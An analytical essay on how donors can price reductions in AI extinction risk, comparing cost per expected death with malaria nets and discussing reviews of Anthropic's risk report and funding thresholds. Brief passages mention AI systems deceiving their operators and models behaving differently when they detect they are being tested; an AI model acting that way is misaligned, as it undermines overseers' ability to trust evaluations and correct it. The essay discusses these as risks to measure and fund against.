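Catastrophic risk can be hard to measure even with access to a company's own evidence. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"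 and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from the company's internal version of the report.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reached a similar verdict in November about AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says the field has no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to seize control, and that even an upper limit on the risk over the next few months is hard to state with confidence. Researchers who might miss a high risk with these methods can't use them to show that a project has lowered the risk by one point.

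### Estimating the change instead

A donor can still choose between two projects without a precise baseline. They need the expected change from each project, averaged over everything they are unsure about. This estimate can guide the choice even if nobody ever observes the change.

Suppose a $100 million project would develop a tool that catches AI systems deceiving their operators. An analyst guesses that the research has a 10% chance of working, and that the company building the most dangerous system has a 20% chance of using the tool. The analyst also guesses that there is a 2% chance that a deceptive AI would otherwise kill everyone, and a 2.5% chance that the tool would prevent this. Multiplying the four numbers gives 1 in 100,000, or a cut in extinction risk of 0.001 percentage points.

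The analyst's estimate still depends on a baseline risk, the 2%. If the true figure were 20%, the cuts from the tool and from any rival project against deceptive AI would both be ten times as large, so their ranking wouldn't change. The baseline matters when the donor compares the tool with work on a different danger, or when a government decides how much to spend in total.

People who set priorities for a living disagree about how much a better estimate of the baseline risk would help. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, a forum post, argues that any probability above 1% makes AI the most important existential risk, and that much the same projects would be worthwhile at 1% as at 99%. Cutting the risk from 10% to 1% is as valuable as cutting it from 99% to 90%, because both add nine points to the chance of survival. In the discussion, the post's writer claims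 instead that both cuts make the future ten times as valuable, but the first raises the chance of survival only from 90% to 99%. One reader who works on prioritization replied that credible estimates would be worth more than billions of dollars of spending on risk reduction, since they determine budgets and how long companies should delay a release for safety tests.

The post is right about choosing among projects against the same danger, and the reader is right about budgets. Many people also support safety measures without a high estimate of the risk. *You don't have to be an AI doomer to support AI safety*, for example, puts the risk over 15 years at 2.76%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced AI. They could want this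 for many reasons and at many levels of estimated risk.

Researchers can check some links in the analyst's chain. NunoSempere's *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026) suggests comparing people whom a training fellowship barely accepted with people it barely rejected. If the first group went on to do much more useful research, the fellowship probably helped. Researchers could also test whether the deception tool works on today's models and ask companies whether they would use it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. It also notes that a model may behave differently in the fixed tests if it detects that it is being tested. So even if the results are good, the last and most important link, from better behaviour in tests to a lower chance of extinction,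 is still a guess.

### When the sign is unknown

If the deception tool fails, the donor loses $100 million and the risk stays where it was. Some projects could raise the risk instead, and then uncertainty does much more damage to the calculation. Imagine a $100 million campaign that would either lower extinction risk by 0.001 points or raise it by the same amount:

| Chance that the campaign helps | Expected cut in risk | Cost per expected death prevented |
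|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 points | $1,200 |
| 60% | 0.0002 points | $6,000 |
| 55% | 0.0001 points | $12,000 |
| 50% | None | No price |
| 45% | A rise of 0.0001 points | The campaign costs lives |

If the analyst's confidence falls from 60% to 55%, the price doubles, and at 50% the campaign is worthless. Few people could say whether their confidence in a political campaign was 50% or 60%.

*Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* quotes a discussion of whether early warnings about AI helped to create DeepMind and OpenAI and sped up AI progress. NunoSempere adds Anthropic to the list, and isn't sure that the AI safety community has done more good than harm. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider a more general argument. If safety measures work for a while but eventually fail, people will have built more powerful systems in the meantime, and the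 failure will do more damage, much as a climber with better equipment can fall from higher up. This argument depends on failure being nearly inevitable. It is much weaker if a measure could hold for good, or if people used the extra time to find a better one.

Whether an action raises or lowers the total risk can also depend on the baseline. Suppose a government is deciding whether to race a hostile rival to build advanced AI. Racing would raise the risk of an accident that kills everyone by a fifth of its present level, but it would also lower the chance that the rival causes an equally bad disaster by two percentage points. If the accident risk is 5%, racing adds one point and removes two, so it makes the world safer. At 50%, racing adds ten points and removes two, so it makes the world more dangerous. The government has to know whether the accident risk is above or below 10%, and it can't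 learn that from the surveys.

Donors can avoid some of this trouble by favouring work that is unlikely to backfire. NunoSempere's example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. They can also start small and watch for harm, or pay for research into whether a campaign would help or harm before funding it. Refusing to fund anything that could conceivably backfire goes too far, since it would rule out nearly all political work, and doing nothing can have bad consequences too.

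### From a cut in risk to a cost per life

The deception tool lowers extinction risk by 0.001 points, which prevents 83,000 expected deaths among people now alive. At $100 million, it costs about $1,200 per expected death prevented. If the estimate has a one in ten chance of being right, and the tool otherwise achieves nothing, that cost rises to about $12,000.

GiveWell (2021), an organisation that looks for the most cost-effective charities, provides the usual comparison. In figures updated in November 2025, it estimated that its four top-rated charities had saved lives for between $3,500 (vitamin A supplements) and $5,500 (malaria nets) per life. The tool is more cost-effective than malaria nets if its estimate has more than a 22% chance of being right, and more cost-effective than vitamin A supplements if that chance is above 34%. GiveWell calls its numbers "extremely rough", even though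 it can draw on randomized trials and count the children who received the treatment, neither of which is possible for extinction.

A one in ten chance may also be too generous for a number that came from multiplying four guesses. Readers of *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a forum post discussed below, pointed to Holden Karnofsky's 2011 argument at GiveWell that donors should not take such estimates literally, even when the analyst has no bias, because a very impressive estimate is more likely to contain a large error than to describe a very impressive project. Suppose a donor starts out thinking that a typical safety project costs $3 billion for each basis point it removes, give or take a factor of ten, and a model then gives an estimate of $10 million for a new project. If the model could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, the donor's best guess should, by standard statistics,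 fall only to about $1 billion. If the model is usually right to within a factor of three, the best guess should fall to about $30 million. A donor who picks the most impressive of 50 rough estimates needs to be especially careful, because that estimate probably ranks first partly by luck.

A higher baseline risk of extinction makes global health work less valuable, which people who expect disaster may not anticipate. A comment on *Thresholds 1: What does good look like for longtermism?* points out that if everyone has only five years left, a child saved from malaria gets five more years instead of about 40. The table assumes that AI would cause extinction in five years or not at all, and that the deception tool has a one in ten chance of working as estimated.

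| Extinction risk | Expected years gained per child saved by a net | Cost per year of life, nets | Cost per year of life, deception tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 39 | $140 | $340 |
| 95% | 7 | $810 | $340 |

Malaria nets are the better buy if the extinction risk is 2%, but the AI safety tool is better if the risk is 95%. A pessimist who gives up on AI safety and donates to malaria charities is therefore choosing the worse option, unless the pessimism is also a reason to think the tool won't work.

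### Worth funding, but not the best use

Official values of a statistical life (VSL) make almost any safety project look good. At a VSL of $10 million, cutting extinction risk by one basis point is worth $340 billion to Americans. A project that costs $100 billion per basis point would easily pass a cost-benefit test, yet $1 billion spent on it would prevent only 8,300 expected deaths worldwide. At GiveWell's price for malaria nets, the same $1 billion would prevent about 180,000 deaths, if net programs could use that much money. At the price of the deception tool, it would prevent 830,000 if the tool's estimate were right.

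A reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* made this objection to Charles Jones's calculations, pointing out that $10 million is 2,000 times what GiveWell's charities need to save a life. The post's writer replied that Jones was trying to persuade policymakers, who already use VSL and count mainly their own citizens. That reply is fair for a government, which can raise taxes if a project is worth more than the consumption it displaces. But a foundation with a fixed budget has to take whatever it spends on one project from another, so it should care about the price of the best alternative.

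NunoSempere uses headphones to explain the difference between what something is worth and what it makes sense to pay for it. A good pair was worth at least $6,000 to the writer in better concentration and mental health, but excellent headphones cost less than $500, so paying $6,000 would be foolish. People make the same mistake when they calculate the enormous value of preventing extinction and then treat it as a reasonable price for safety research.

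Large funders use a funding bar, the least good per dollar that they will accept. GiveWell compares programmes with giving cash to very poor people, and since May 2026 has funded those that do at least six times as much good per dollar. The more money it expects to have, the lower it sets the bar. *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) applies the same idea to a whole budget. It was published by Coefficient Giving, a large foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which aimed to give GiveWell an amount at which the last dollar would do roughly as much good as the last dollar of Coefficient Giving's own grants. Funders should hold safety projects to the same bar as their other grants.

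### Prices for a basis point

In November 2021, Linch Zhang asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money, how much they would pay to remove one basis point of existential risk. He answered $100 million to $1 billion himself, but called the figures off-the-cuff. A year later, he thought the true price was more likely higher than lower. NunoSempere's review collects his answer and several others. The table converts each price into a cost per expected death, assuming that all of the risk is extinction risk.

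| Price of one basis point | Where it comes from | Cost per expected death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | A reader's guess for campaigns to slow AI | $1.20 |
| $5.4 million | NunoSempere: fund eagerly below this | $6.50 |
| $27 million | NunoSempere: median for technical safety research | $33 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | Zhang, 2021 | $120 to $1,200 |
| $3 billion | NunoSempere: never fund above this | $3,600 |
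| $2.9 billion to $4.6 billion | The price at which a project matches GiveWell's charities | $3,500 to $5,500 |
| $20 billion | Open Philanthropy, 2021 | $24,000 |

The prices differ so much partly because they are answers to different questions. NunoSempere got the $5.4 million price by dividing all the money donors might have for reducing existential risk, $3 billion to $15 billion, by the total risk, 7% to 30%. At that price, donors could afford to remove the whole risk. The $3 billion price is based on the largest effort humanity could plausibly make, with 10 million to 100 million people working for 5 to 50 years to bring the risk from 100% to zero.

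The Open Philanthropy figure comes from an interview with Ajeya Cotra, who then worked there. She mentioned a price of $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point, as a deliberately cautious estimate for research into faster responses to new diseases, and she expected work on AI to be cheaper. At that price, the research costs about five times as much as GiveWell's charities for each life saved among people now alive, so it is the better use of money only if future generations count for a good deal.

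*Thresholds 1: What does good look like for longtermism?* found that most answers to Zhang's question clustered around $1 billion. They may have clustered only because people read each other's answers. Some people may also have meant different things by a basis point. Removing one basis point from this century's total risk is about a hundredth as valuable as removing one from the risk in every year of the century.

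NunoSempere's model of safety research also shows that an average price can mislead. The median price is $27 million per basis point, but the average is $94 billion because in a few simulations the research removes almost no risk, which makes the price extremely high. Averaging the risk removed per dollar, then converting the result to a price, gives $7.4 million per basis point. A donor with a fixed budget wants to remove as much risk as possible, so they should use this last figure. For example, if $100 million is equally likely to remove one basis point or a hundredth of one, the two prices average about $5 billion per basis point, but the expected cut is about half a basis point, so the price is about $200 million per basis point.

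*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses a smaller unit. A microdoom is a one in a million chance of existential catastrophe, or a hundredth of a basis point. Preventing one saves about 8,000 people in expectation, which the post values at $40 million, using a price of $5,000 per life. The post then estimates how many microdooms one more person working on AI safety would prevent:

| Assumption | Microdooms prevented per career |
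|---|---|
| Growing the field from 350 to 10,000 people removes 10 points, the same amount for each person | 10 |
| 100,000 people would remove 20 points, with each new person adding less than the last | 49 |
| The field's 350 people have removed 10 points, and a tenth of them did 90% of the work | 286 on average, 31 for the median person |

The results depend almost entirely on the assumed totals. In the first row, 10 points divided among 9,650 new people is 10 microdooms each, but the calculation gives no evidence that the true total is 10 points rather than 0.01. The second row has a less obvious problem, which is that on the post's curve the first 350 people would already have removed about 10 of the 20 points. That would make a few hundred researchers one of the most successful groups in history. NunoSempere assumes that the safety community has removed between 0.01 and 2 points, and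 puts its size at 300 to 10,000 people. If 10,000 people have removed 0.01 points, the average person has prevented a hundredth of a microdoom, which would still save about 80 people in expectation.

### Ranking projects

These prices are too uncertain to rank projects with similar cost-effectiveness, but they can separate projects that differ by a factor of 100. The natural measure is the expected reduction in total extinction risk, in basis points per dollar. The share of a particular danger that a project removes is a poor substitute. For example, spending $1 billion to cut a 10% danger to 9.8% removes only a fiftieth of that danger but prevents about 17 million expected deaths, while spending the same amount to halve a 0.2% danger prevents about 8.3 million.

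A project can also be worth funding even if extinction remains likely after it succeeds. Suppose the risk is 95% and 90 projects could each cut it by one point. Funding them all would lower the risk to 5%, but a foundation that rejected each project because it left humanity "still doomed" would leave the risk at 95%.

A high baseline is a reason to drop a project only if the project will achieve less as a result. That can happen if safety is so far behind that extra research adds little, as on the S-shaped curve described earlier. It can also happen if the chance of survival is practically zero, which is very different from 5%. Doubling a one-in-a-billion chance of survival saves about eight people in expectation, and $50,000 spent on malaria nets saves more. People who believe that survival would take extraordinary luck have a reason to spend their money elsewhere, but most people who put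 the risk at 95% don't believe that.

### Where a simple ranking goes wrong

Some projects are useful only in combination. A test that reveals a dangerous AI system does little good if no regulator can block the system's release, and a regulator with that power can't use it well without a test. If each project costs $100 million and together they cut extinction risk by ten basis points, a donor who judges them separately will reject both. As a pair they cost $20 million per basis point, which most of the funders above would pay. Analysts should therefore rank such projects as a bundle.

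They should also avoid counting the benefit twice. Once the test exists, the regulator's backers can truthfully claim that their $100 million removed all ten basis points, and the test's backers can say the same about theirs. NunoSempere mentions the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined. Here it gives each group five basis points. The full ten is still the right number for a donor deciding whether to fund the second project after someone else has funded the first.

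Prices also rise as the best opportunities run out. GiveWell illustrates this with a malaria charity that could spend $1 million on nets where the disease is worst, saving 200 lives at $5,000 each, and another $2 million in safer areas, saving 250 at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700 per life, but early donors save lives for $5,000 each and later ones for $8,000. On the microdoom post's curve, the 350th person in AI safety prevents about 50 microdooms, the 3,500th about five and the 35,000th half of one. A price from 2021 is therefore a poor guide in a field that has grown since, unless new problems have created new opportunities just as quickly. For the same reason, a large funder should usually spread its money, moving to the next kind of project when the first becomes more expensive.

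The hardest exception is plans that could make things worse. People who think survival is unlikely can justify bolder gambles because they have less to lose. Suppose a plan saves everyone if it works and kills everyone if it fails. It raises the chance of survival only if it is more likely to work than humanity is to survive without it. A plan with a 10% chance of working would double a 5% chance of survival, but for someone who puts survival at 98%, it would be indefensible because it would cut that chance to 10%. Most research will probably fail too, but its failure leaves humanity no worse off, so it can be worth funding whatever the baseline chance of survival.

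The objection is that the case for a dangerous gamble depends on the chance of survival without it, which nobody can measure. Suppose someone is 80% sure that this chance is 5%, but thinks there is a 20% chance that it is 50%. The average is 14%, so the plan with a 10% chance of working would make survival less likely. This modest doubt reverses the decision, though it would hardly affect the case for the deception tool. The danger is greater if many groups could each start such a plan on their own. Their estimates will differ, and the most pessimistic group will act first, exposing everyone who disagrees to the risk.
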